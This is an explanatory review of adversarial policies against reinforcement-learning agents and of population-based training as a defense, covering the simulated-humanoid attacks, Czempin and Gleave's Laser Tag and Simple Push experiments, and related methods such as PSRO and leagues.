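# Population-based training as a defense against adversarial policies

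## What is an adversarial policy, and why does self-play not prevent it?

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular AI agent. It wins by exploiting that agent's mistakes, and it often plays so badly that almost any other opponent would beat it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some of the field's best-known systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the Dota 2 team OpenAI Five, relied on self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, an earlier copy of itself, or one partner that learns alongside it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent trained this way can still be vulnerable to an adversarial policy, even though it has spent its whole training facing an opponent that tries to beat it. One proposed remedy is population-based training, in which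 the agent trains against many opponents instead of one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested it as a defense.

### Policies, equilibria and exploitability

The setting is a two-player Markov game. At each timestep, each player observes some or all of the game's state and picks an action. The state and the two actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss.

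A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that a player uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It can be random, assigning a probability to each action. A player's return is the sum of its rewards over the game, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and the player's objective is to maximize its expected return.

A policy's performance depends on its opponent. A best response to an opponent is a policy that earns the highest expected return against it. If each player's policy is a best response to the other's, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, and the pair forms a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees the player at least a certain expected return against any opponent, called the value of the game. This is because the opponent cannot gain by deviating from the equilibrium, and the player loses only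 what the opponent gains.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Write J(π′, π) for the expected return of an opponent who plays π′ against the policy π, and v* for the value of the game to that opponent. Then:

exploitability(π) = max over all π′ of J(π′, π) − v*

A policy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent can win against it. Like much of the literature, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this quantity over the two players, so that a single number describes a pair of policies. The average is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

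Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example of an adversarial policy. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25. The opponent who always plays paper is still a weak player, because anyone who notices can answer with scissors and win every game.

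In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate a best response exactly, but researchers can train an opponent against the policy and measure how often it wins. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack proves little about how robust the policy is. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. To tell the two apart, they suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes.

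### Why self-play ought to work, and how it fails

The theoretical case for self-play rests on a procedure called fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In each round, a player computes a best response to the average of all the policies so far and adds that response to the average. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average shrinks to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the average approaches playing each move a third of the time. In practice, self-play approximates this procedure with less computation. The agent takes some learning steps against its current or recent opponent, the opponent does the same, and they repeat.

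The approximation can break down because the game contains cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on transitivity, where an agent that beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This holds if every agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent always wins. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that always counters its last opponent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning each time without improving overall. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games are purely one or the other.

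Self-play can also settle into a local equilibrium. The learning algorithms search by making small changes to a network's weights, so two agents may reach a point where no small change helps either of them, even though some very different policy would. Gleave, in an interview with Filan (2020), described the result as a shared blind spot, where training does not push either agent to repair a weakness that the other never exploits.

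Self-play may also never find a best response. Fictitious play requires one in every round, but a self-play agent typically trains only briefly before its opponent changes again. Czempin and Gleave note that the network may even be unable to represent the optimal policy. For example, a network that always picks a single move can be exploited in rock-paper-scissors however long it trains.

More recent work suggests that these defects are less serious than the older theory implies. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, agree that naive self-play can produce maximally exploitable policies. But over 7,000 training runs on five games, they found that methods built on fictitious play and its relatives did no better than ordinary self-play algorithms with well-chosen settings, including a stronger push than usual to keep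 the policy random. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), self-play with an added term that encourages randomness provably comes close to a Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states.

It is unclear how reassuring this is for larger problems. Rudolph and colleagues chose games such as Liar's Dice and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves because a computer can calculate exact exploitability in them within two minutes. A computer can't do this for a simulated robot with dozens of continuous joint readings, and a bound that grows with the number of states gives little information about how exploitable the robot's policy is, so the way to find out is to attack it.

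### The attack on simulated humanoids

Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents mostly altered the agent's input directly, for example by adding faint noise to the pixels it received. Gleave and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, since another driver can influence what a self-driving car's camera records only by acting on the road. So they allowed the attacker only to play the game as the opponent. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the agent that follows the adversarial policy is called the adversary.

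They also assumed that the victim's policy is frozen, as it would be if a company tested a system and then deployed it unchanged. This makes the attacker's job much easier, because a victim that has stopped learning is just another part of the environment. At each timestep, the adversary chooses an action and the victim's fixed policy supplies the other. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem and can use any standard algorithm on it. It needs to be able to play the victim as often as it likes, but it doesn't need to see the network's weights.

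The victims were agents that Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained to play contact games in a physics simulator and then released. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line behind a humanoid blocker. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo two wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other. The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. This is a step towards fictitious play and should have given some protection against cycles. Each adversary started from random weights and trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, rewarded only for winning. That took about eight hours on four processor cores.

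In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent trained by self-play. It fell to the ground and lay there in contorted positions without ever standing up, and the runner fell over too, although nothing blocked its way. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and it won 93% of the time against the median victim, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper, according to slides by Gleave and colleagues. Sumo was harder because a wrestler who falls loses at once. The adversary there learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one victim but less well than normal play against the other two. When four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids, the attack mostly failed. This may be because an ant has fewer joints with which to confuse an opponent or because it is harder to knock off balance,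 and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Gleave and colleagues tested this by blinding the runner, replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of episodes against the adversary, but it lost 78% against a normal blocker, many more than it lost when it could see. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

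These figures form a cycle in which the normal blocker beats the blind runner, the blind runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the sighted runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker. This is odd for this kind of game, since among humans a professional athlete reliably beats an amateur. Gleave suggested to Filan that non-transitivity may depend on the policies as much as on the game. For example, adding a rule that makes a perfect player resign whenever it recognises one particular weak opponent creates a cycle without changing the game.

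An independent reproduction, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, supports the main result. In You Shall Not Pass, its adversary won 71% of episodes, and its blind runner won over 99%. Blinding did not help in the other games, although Gleave and colleagues had reported a similar trend there. The reproduction attributes this discrepancy to a difference in how the two teams froze the opponent's position. The claim that the adversary works through the victim's observations is therefore best supported in You Shall Not Pass.

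If the runner and its normal blocker had been in a Nash equilibrium, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. An adversarial blocker won 86%, so the pair was far from a Nash equilibrium. There is evidence that self-play had instead brought them to a local equilibrium, where small changes to either policy no longer helped. Gleave told Filan that when the team ran the same attack starting from the normal opponent instead of random weights, the opponent did not improve at all. A new network did find a winning strategy, after starting without whatever the two partners had in common and training for 20 million timesteps against a victim whose policy was fixed.

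### Fine-tuning against the adversary

The obvious defense is adversarial training, in which the victim practises against the attack. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions in You Shall Not Pass. In "single" training, the runner, as the victim, continued to learn against the adversary alone. In "dual" training, it faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random each episode. Both versions ran for 20 million timesteps, as long as the adversary had trained.

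The runner became robust to the adversary it had trained against, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10% after both single and dual training. (The paper's win rates differ by a point between evaluations.) But after single training, the runner could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. Dual training preserved most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the original runner had relied on cues that are useful against a normal opponent but easy for a hostile one to manipulate.

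They then repeated the attack, training new adversaries from scratch against the fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. In the slides, a new adversary wins 88% of the time against the fine-tuned runner and 76% against the original runner, which it had not trained against. So fine-tuning had prepared the runner for the first adversary but not for new ones.

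Retraining did have some effect, though. The first adversary won without touching the runner, whereas the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Tripping is at least a recognisable way to stop a runner, and Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, took the change to mean that the hardened policies were meaningfully more robust. That seems a generous description of a policy that loses 88% of its games, but the change does suggest that the easiest kind of exploit no longer worked. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found simple retraining inadequate against a different form of the attack. PATROL, a more elaborate retraining method, did work against that attack, but only with a single victim and a single adversary in a zero-sum game, and assuming the defender knows the attacker's agent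 in advance.

Gleave and colleagues still thought the defense was worth scaling up. They had in mind a form of population-based training in which new agents continually join a pool of opponents and each agent trains against a fixed opponent for long periods. The growing pool would give agents more varied opponents than a single partner can provide. The long periods would give each agent time to get near a best response, making training less likely to stall in a local equilibrium.

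## How does training against a population of opponents work?

Czempin and Gleave call their method population-based reinforcement learning (PBRL). One agent, the protagonist, trains against a population of n opponents that learn alongside it. This is simpler than the scheme Gleave and colleagues had sketched, because no new agents join the population after training begins.

The paper's byline lists the University of California, Berkeley, and the Technical University of Munich. Gleave's CV lists Czempin as a student Gleave advised. Gleave was completing a PhD at Berkeley and had co-founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in January 2022. FAR.AI's *All Publications* page includes the later papers on Go but not this one. Czempin and Gleave presented the work in 2022 at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop without formal proceedings, and they last revised it in January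 2023.

### The objective and the procedure

PBRL aims for the policy that does best against its worst opponent. With J(π′, π) again standing for the expected return of an opponent π′ against the policy π, the objective is:

min over π of max over π′ of J(π′, π)

The inner maximum is the most any opponent can win from π, and the outer minimum chooses the π that minimizes this amount. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result is the value of the game, so a policy that achieves it has zero exploitability.

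No one can search all possible opponents, so PBRL trains n of them as a stand-in:

1. Create a protagonist and n opponents. The opponents share one network architecture and one objective, which is to beat the protagonist. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.
2. Freeze the protagonist and train each opponent against it.
3. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.
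4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every agent has trained for the same total number of timesteps.

All the agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Czempin and Gleave chose it because it had worked well for self-play in complex games and because earlier research on adversarial policies had used it.

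In step 2, each opponent is in the same position as an attacker with a frozen victim, so each round puts the protagonist through n short attacks and then trains it on the results. Gleave and colleagues had suggested that repeatedly fine-tuning a finished victim might protect it against a range of adversaries. PBRL does something similar from the start of training. An earlier code project from Berkeley, HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses* (2020), also explored alternating training as a defense, under the name "training in bursts".

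### What it costs

The protagonist and each of its n opponents train for T timesteps, for a total of (n + 1)T. If T is 25 million, the total is 2.025 billion timesteps with 80 opponents and 75 million with two. The opponents can train in parallel, so wall-clock time need not grow as fast as computation. The trained protagonist is a single network, and it takes no more compute to run than an agent trained by self-play.

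Enlarging the population adds training only for the opponents. The protagonist gets 25 million timesteps whatever the population size, so a larger population gives it more varied opponents but less practice against each. If it divides its time evenly among 80 opponents, it trains against each for 312,500 timesteps, while each opponent trains against it for 25 million.

### Why more opponents should help

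Training against one adversary may just move the protagonist from one of the local equilibria described above to another, where it can handle that adversary but not the next one. This seems to have happened to the fine-tuned runner. PBRL trains against a larger set of opponents, which covers more of the possible strategies, so one opponent may exploit a weakness that another misses.

Czempin and Gleave add that a new adversary will probably resemble an opponent the protagonist has already met, because both learn in much the same way. If this is right, a larger population should expose the protagonist to more exploits. Suppose 5% of random starting networks would learn a particular exploit. The chance that at least one of n opponents learns it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 opponents and 98% for 80. For an exploit that only 1% of starting networks would learn, the chance with 80 opponents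 is 55%. Training against a population should therefore deal with common exploits fairly quickly but leave many rare ones in place, and an attacker can look for those by training from many random seeds.

This calculation probably overestimates the defense. It treats the opponents as n independent attacks on the finished protagonist, but they have trained alongside the protagonist from the beginning and keep their weights from one round to the next. A real attacker starts with a new network. That difference mattered in You Shall Not Pass, where an attack from random weights succeeded and an attack that started from the runner's usual opponent failed. The opponents in a population could fail in the same way. Having more of them makes it less likely that they all miss the same weakness, but they all share a training history with the protagonist.

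Czempin and Gleave suggest that it may be easier for a network to learn one generally sound policy, close to a Nash equilibrium, than a special trick for each of 80 very different opponents. To use the tricks, the network would have to recognise each opponent and store the right response to it. This argument seems plausible if the opponents really are different, but if they all have the same habits, one narrow trick will beat the whole population.

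PBRL depends heavily on diversity among the opponents, but only the random seeds provide it, because nothing rewards an opponent for differing from the others. While the protagonist is frozen, all n opponents face the same learning problem, and if they all find the same best response, the population becomes n copies of one policy. In rock-paper-scissors, every opponent would learn the same counter to the protagonist's current move, and training would cycle the same way with 80 opponents as with one. PBRL needs a game complicated enough for learners with different seeds to settle on different solutions, so it relies on the same tendency to get stuck in local solutions that causes trouble for self-play.

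Czempin and Gleave also conjecture that PBRL will help in the way adversarial training helps image classifiers, which learn from deliberately altered images. However, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes an experiment in which adversarially trained classifiers defeated typical attack methods but were still highly vulnerable to altered images made for another model. Similarly, a protagonist might learn to withstand the attacks its own opponents tend to find but remain vulnerable to others.

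### An average is not a worst case

Czempin and Gleave do not specify how the protagonist divides its training among the opponents, or whether the more dangerous ones count for more. The simplest reading is that they all count equally. In that case, the protagonist is minimizing the average return of its opponents π₁, …, πₙ:

(1/n) × [J(π₁, π) + … + J(πₙ, π)]

Training against a population lowers the opponents' average return, which is a different target from the minimax objective. The average can be no higher than the return of the most successful opponent in the population, which can be no higher than the return of the best possible opponent. Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent's return.

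Suppose that at some point in training for rock-paper-scissors, 19 of 20 opponents always play rock and the other always plays scissors. A protagonist that always plays paper beats the 19 and loses to the one, for an average score of (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9. No other policy has a higher average, yet this one is as exploitable as a policy can be, because the scissors player beats it every time.

Now suppose the protagonist is trained to do as well as possible against its toughest opponent in the population instead. Its best policy is to play rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, which wins an average of 1/3 a game against both kinds of opponent. This is safer, but an opponent that always plays paper would win an average of 2/3 a game against it. Training doesn't prepare the protagonist for that opponent, because no opponent in the population plays paper. Optimizing for the worst case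 instead of the average therefore fixes only part of the problem, and the rest depends on which opponents are in the population.

The alternation in PBRL partly corrects this. In the next round, the 19 rock players would learn to play scissors, and always playing paper would stop winning. But this works only if the opponents find the weakness while the protagonist still has time to respond, and the final version of the protagonist has to face attackers without further training.

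### Other ways to use a population

The name "population-based training" comes from a method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017 for a different purpose, tuning hyperparameters. These are the settings of a learning algorithm that people otherwise choose by hand, such as the size of each update step. Many networks train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, the weaker ones copy the weights and settings of the stronger ones, and the method then varies the copied settings slightly. Apart from this copying, the networks do not need to interact.

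In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues applied the idea to a capture-the-flag video game, where members of the population served as one another's teammates and opponents. Czempin and Gleave cite this work as the source of PBRL, but their version is much simpler, with a single protagonist and opponents that keep the same settings throughout. Leaving out the copying may help a defense, since agents that copy one another become more alike.

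Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, have a stronger basis in game theory. Each player has a growing population of policies (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*). In each round, the algorithm treats the choice of a policy from the population as a single move and computes a Nash equilibrium of this much smaller game. The equilibrium gives each policy a probability. Each player then trains a new policy as a best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture and adds that policy to its own population.

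PSRO addresses some of the problems above. Unlike PBRL, it keeps old policies, so a player is penalized for forgetting how to beat them. It also weights policies by their role in the equilibrium, so 19 identical rock players would count for no more than one. If every best response is exact, PSRO eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game, although in the worst case it has to add every deterministic policy first.

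In a large game, researchers have to stop long before that, and PSRO does not guarantee that exploitability falls along the way. McAleer and colleagues give an example with three strategies. A player who knows only the first can lose at most 1 point a game. PSRO then adds the second strategy, which beats the first, and the player switches to it completely. But a third strategy, not yet in the population, wins 2 points a game from the second, so the player's exploitability has doubled. Playing the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third would have reduced it to 2/3. (McAleer and colleagues add the two players' figures, giving 2, 4 and 4/3.) They propose variants of PSRO that choose the mixture against an opponent who can use any strategy, and these find the safer mixture.

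AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a "league" whose members had different roles. Ray, the software library that Czempin and Gleave used for training, includes a simplified version of the league as example code. In this version, the main policies are the current main agent and its earlier versions. Main exploiters train only against main policies, while league exploiters train against any policy in the league. Exploiters therefore play much the same role as adversaries. The original AlphaStar also reset its exploiters to an earlier starting point from time to time, which PBRL never does with its opponents. Resetting gave the exploiters a chance to find attacks that a long-standing opponent would miss.

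Outsiders cannot easily check whether the league made AlphaStar hard to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recommends looking for adversarial policies against agents trained by methods other than self-play, but notes that no open-source replication of AlphaStar existed at the time.

Two other projects used populations specifically for robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) trained an agent while a population of adversaries disturbed the physics of its environment. They used a population because an agent trained against a single adversary could still be highly exploitable by new ones. The adversaries started from different random weights, as in PBRL, but were not players in a game. Kuutti and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a driving policy against several adversarial vehicles that learned at the same time. Czempin and Gleave call this the most relevant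 earlier defense. Driving is only partly competitive, however, and a car that treats all other traffic as hostile will drive badly. Kuutti and colleagues therefore also penalized the policy for straying too far from the human-like driving it had learned by imitation.

PBRL omits many of the mechanisms in PSRO and leagues that might make an agent safer, but this makes the effect of population size easier to measure. The protagonist trains for the same length of time in every run and the opponents all train the same way, so a comparison between 20 opponents and 80 does not have to account for changes in matchmaking, exploiters or equilibrium weights. Total opponent training still rises with the number of opponents, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

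## How much harder were the agents to exploit, and what weaknesses remained?

Czempin and Gleave tested PBRL in two small games, Laser Tag and Simple Push. In each game they trained victims for 25 million timesteps, some by self-play and some by PBRL. They then froze the victims and trained new adversaries against them for up to 50 million timesteps. Each setting normally had five victims with different random seeds, and three adversaries attacked each victim.

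The main measure of robustness was how long an adversary had to train before it outperformed the victim. Timbers and colleagues suggested this kind of measure, which can improve while exploitability in the strict sense stays the same.

### Laser Tag

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score a point for hitting each other with a beam of light. Czempin and Gleave made the game zero-sum by also taking a point from the player who was hit. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to the sides and two behind, so it often must act without knowing where its opponent is. Both players have the same abilities, so the value of the game is zero, and an adversary with an average return above zero outperforms its victim.

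Against self-play victims, adversaries reached this point after fewer than 15 million timesteps on average, less than 60% of the time the victims had trained for. Undertraining probably doesn't explain this, because the paper that introduced the game used only 3 million timesteps of self-play. But the results varied a lot between victims, and some were hard to exploit at all.

Czempin and Gleave then trained protagonists against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. The time an adversary needed to exploit them generally rose with population size. With 80 opponents, it was almost double the time needed against self-play, or somewhere below 30 million timesteps. The curves are noisy and each setting had five victims, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than the difference between any two neighboring sizes.

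The gains also shrank as the population grew. Vinitsky and colleagues had seen diminishing returns in much smaller populations. Czempin and Gleave thought one cause might be that the adversaries in that work shared a fixed amount of training, so each got less of it in a larger population. But the gains shrank in PBRL even though it gives every opponent the full 25 million timesteps. The first 20 opponents may find most of the common exploits, with later ones mostly finding them again, or the protagonist may get less practice against each opponent in a larger population. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

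### Simple Push

Simple Push takes place on a continuous plane with two randomly placed landmarks, a target and a decoy. There are two players, a defender and an aggressor, and only the defender knows which landmark is the target. In Czempin and Gleave's zero-sum version, the aggressor gains reward when the defender is far from the target and loses reward when the aggressor is far from it. An adversary can play either side.

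The attack didn't work in Simple Push at first. Gleave and colleagues had suggested that adversarial policies are easier to find when the victim observes more dimensions, and Simple Push has very few. Czempin and Gleave therefore added a message channel. At each timestep, each player sends its opponent one of 50 tokens, which have no direct effect on movement or reward. A player has no reason to send its opponent anything helpful, so an optimal policy would ignore the messages, but they might confuse an imperfect one. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25. Larger channels made training slower and less stable, so Czempin and Gleave chose 50.

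With the channel in place, self-play aggressors were exploitable. After 25 million timesteps, an adversary playing the defender got almost twice the return of the defender that had trained alongside the victim. But an adversary playing the aggressor needed about 20 million timesteps just to match the normal aggressor, and was only slightly better after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave attribute this difference to the aggressor having to watch the defender to work out which landmark is the target, which lets the defender mislead it. They therefore used PBRL to protect the aggressor.

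Czempin and Gleave trained aggressors against 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents. Because the two sides of the game are unequal, they counted an attack as successful if the adversary's return was higher than the average return of the aggressor's own opponents at the end of training, rather than higher than zero. After 25 million timesteps, adversaries were getting about the same return as those opponents, so they had gained almost nothing by training specifically against the aggressor. Two opponents worked as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave treat self-play as PBRL with one opponent, so the whole improvement came from adding a second. If each network's training is counted separately, the second opponent raised total training from 50 million timesteps to 75 million.

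They suggest that the two games differ because Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation in the details. Two opponents may be enough to cover the strategies in Simple Push. They also suggest that a little diversity may be enough to overcome the weakness created by the message channel.

The second explanation makes the Simple Push result less impressive. An aggressor that trains with one defender may come to rely on that defender's messages, for example if certain tokens happen to go with certain targets. Two defenders with different seeds probably won't share the same habits, so an aggressor that trains with both may learn to ignore the messages. If this happened, PBRL repaired a weakness that the experimenters had added, and the victim could repair it without giving up information it needed. The runner in You Shall Not Pass had a harder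 problem, because it needed to see its opponent to get past a normal blocker.

### Attackers that keep training

PBRL delayed successful attacks but did not prevent them. In Simple Push, adversaries that trained for 50 million timesteps slightly outperformed the PBRL victims. In Laser Tag, adversaries that kept training also came to outperform PBRL victims on average. The average adversary against self-play victims, however, got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so these undefended agents appeared more robust by the end of the attack.

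In the introduction to the workshop version, Czempin and Gleave wrote that self-play was "comparatively more robust against attackers that train longer." They dropped this sentence from the introduction to the final version but still reported the finding with the results. They also added that training an adversary may be less stable against a self-play victim than against a PBRL victim, because the results of adversaries attacking self-play spread further apart as training went on, while the results against PBRL varied less.

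A late decline wouldn't matter to many attackers, because they can save copies of their networks during training, test them against the frozen victim and use the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adversary's return falls from 100 after 15 million timesteps to −300 after 50 million, while another's rises from 50 to 200. Their average return falls from 75 to −50, even though each attacker has a saved copy that beats its victim and the best copies average 150. More generally, the average of the adversaries' best returns is never lower than the peak of their average curve. Self-play victims had already lost to the average adversary by 15 million timesteps, so the later decline is little evidence that self-play is safer.

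The decline would matter more if the attacker couldn't test its copies, for example because it had few chances to play the victim or couldn't see the results. It would also matter if the victim changed after the attack began. Instability probably explains only part of the decline. In the workshop version, Czempin and Gleave attributed it to "some strong victims," and an attacker facing such a victim may have no winning copy to save. A fair comparison would use the best copy from every attack, at the same training budget, against each kind of victim. It would also test those copies in new games, since the copy with the best test score may have been partly lucky.

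### Comparing the attacker's budget with the defender's

In Laser Tag, using PBRL to train a protagonist against 80 opponents takes 81 times as much training as self-play, but slightly less than doubles the time an attacker needs. A successful attack takes up to 60% as much training as the average self-play victim received, but only about 1.5% of the PBRL defender's total. By this measure, the PBRL defender is much worse off, even though its agent is harder to beat.

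Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation PBRL needs is often tolerable. Defenders may be able to limit how often an attacker can play the victim, for instance by offering access only through a rate-limited service. They also often have far more computing power than attackers. Czempin and Gleave write that PBRL probably wouldn't stop a nation-state but might stop many attackers with few resources. In some games, such as Simple Push, a small population is enough.

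The rate-limit argument holds only for some limits. Going by the Laser Tag averages, a limit of 20 million timesteps would stop a typical attack on a protagonist trained against 80 opponents but allow one on a self-play agent. A limit of 5 million would stop both attacks, and 50 million would stop neither. A rate limit also does nothing once an attacker has its own copy of the victim. The argument about weak attackers is also limited, because one well-funded attacker can train an adversary and share it.

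Czempin and Gleave also point out that extra self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has stopped improving, whereas PBRL lets a defender put spare computing power to use. This is true, but with the computing power needed to train one protagonist with 80 opponents, a defender could instead train 27 self-play agents, attack each of them for 50 million timesteps and deploy the one that held up best. Some self-play victims in Laser Tag resisted attack, so this might work fairly well, although the chosen agent might just have faced unlucky attackers. Czempin and Gleave did not try it. They suggest getting more from the same computing power by training fewer opponents but rewarding them for being different from one another, or by using a more advanced method such as PSRO.

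It is also unclear how large a population a harder game would need. If the number of opponents had to grow with the number of possible game states, PBRL would quickly require too much compute to be practical, since each opponent would also take longer to train. Czempin and Gleave think the number probably depends more on how many high-level strategies a game has. They note that some simple games are strategically very complex, while some video games with a huge number of states have only a few sensible strategies. Their two games are consistent with this idea but are too few to test it.

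All of these results come from a single attack method. The adversaries and the opponents in the population both learned by PPO, so the protagonists had practiced against learners much like their attackers. This test favors a defense that relies on new adversaries resembling old opponents. In 2021, Wu and colleagues had already published a variant of the attack that also trains the adversary to draw the victim's attention. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that a different attack might exploit even their hardened victims.

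### Evidence from other games

An earlier trial, the project behind the "training in bursts" code described above, used a population in You Shall Not Pass. Sergei Volodin, a master's student at the Swiss university EPFL, ran it as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists the project, with "Adam" as mentor, and slides by Gleave and colleagues cite it as Volodin et al. (2020).

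Volodin alternated between fine-tuning the runner and its opponents, for periods that grew longer. In half of the episodes the runner faced the normal blocker, and in the rest it faced one of five adversaries that had started from random weights. The runner ended up losing most of the time. Adversaries from this run and from a simpler run with only one adversary beat it easily. The five adversaries were also weak, and could not beat the runners from the simpler run. Volodin's explanation was that the runner had to deal with six different opponents using a network no larger than any one of theirs.

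This is only a weak warning for PBRL. PBRL trains its protagonist from the start, while Volodin fine-tuned an existing runner. The run with five adversaries also added a term that encouraged random actions, so its result can't be attributed to the number of opponents alone. HumanCompatibleAI notes that the project could not reproduce earlier results with RLlib, the library Czempin and Gleave later used, and switched to another one for the learning step. Since the runner and its adversaries both turned out weak, the training itself may have failed. Still, Volodin's result casts some doubt on the idea that a network facing many opponents will learn one generally sound policy instead of struggling to handle each of them.

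*FightLadder* (2024), which introduces a set of fighting games for testing competitive learning methods, provides a better-controlled comparison. It trained agents to play Street Fighter, froze the best agent from each method and trained a new PPO opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. This is nearly the same attack that Czempin and Gleave used. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen. Elo ratings are based on match results, and higher ratings mean stronger play. Independent PPO is a form of self-play in which two agents learn against each other.

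| Training method in *FightLadder* | Timesteps, millions (left / right) | Elo (left / right) | New opponent's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO agents were much stronger players than the independent PPO agents, but a new opponent could still beat them about nine times out of ten. The developers conclude that methods like these can improve robustness, because new opponents won 99% of the time against an agent trained only to beat the game's built-in opponent. But the league and PSRO agents were not clearly more robust than the independent PPO agents, since the results differ by only a few percentage points in either direction and, with three seeds,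 the margins of error are up to five points. Human players also found simple ways to beat the agents fairly consistently, such as crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment.

These results don't contradict the ones from Laser Tag, because the new opponents in Street Fighter trained until they stopped improving. Their win rates measure how badly the agents could lose, not how long it took to learn to beat them, so a population may have slowed the attackers there too. The population methods began with copies of one pretrained agent, which probably made their members more alike than opponents that started with different random weights. Still, the results suggest that in a complicated game, a population can make an agent much stronger against ordinary opponents while leaving it almost as exploitable as before.

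The 7,000-run study by Rudolph and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, also included PSRO. Methods from three families failed to beat ordinary policy-gradient algorithms, the class that includes PPO. The families were fictitious play, double oracle (the procedure behind PSRO), and counterfactual regret minimization, which adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then reran the best five with ten new seeds.

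PSRO usually did much worse than the policy-gradient methods, although it found exact equilibria with some seeds in one game, a small version of Hex with hidden moves. When the trained agents played one another, PPO beat PSRO by an average of 0.28 to 0.49 points per match, depending on the game.

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) classifies PSRO as a variant of population-based training, so this is evidence against at least one close relative of PBRL. It isn't a test of PBRL itself, which has no equilibrium calculation and keeps training the same opponents throughout. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are similar to one another, that they tested only the original version of PSRO, and that their early experiments suggested all the methods would keep improving beyond the 10 million timesteps they allowed.

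The study is more directly relevant to the self-play baseline, because Czempin and Gleave also trained their self-play agents with PPO and Laser Tag is also a game with hidden information. Self-play with the stronger push towards randomness that Rudolph and colleagues used might have produced less exploitable victims in Laser Tag with a small fraction of the compute needed for 80 opponents, but Czempin and Gleave did not make that comparison.

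## What happened when FAR.AI tried to defend Go-playing AIs?

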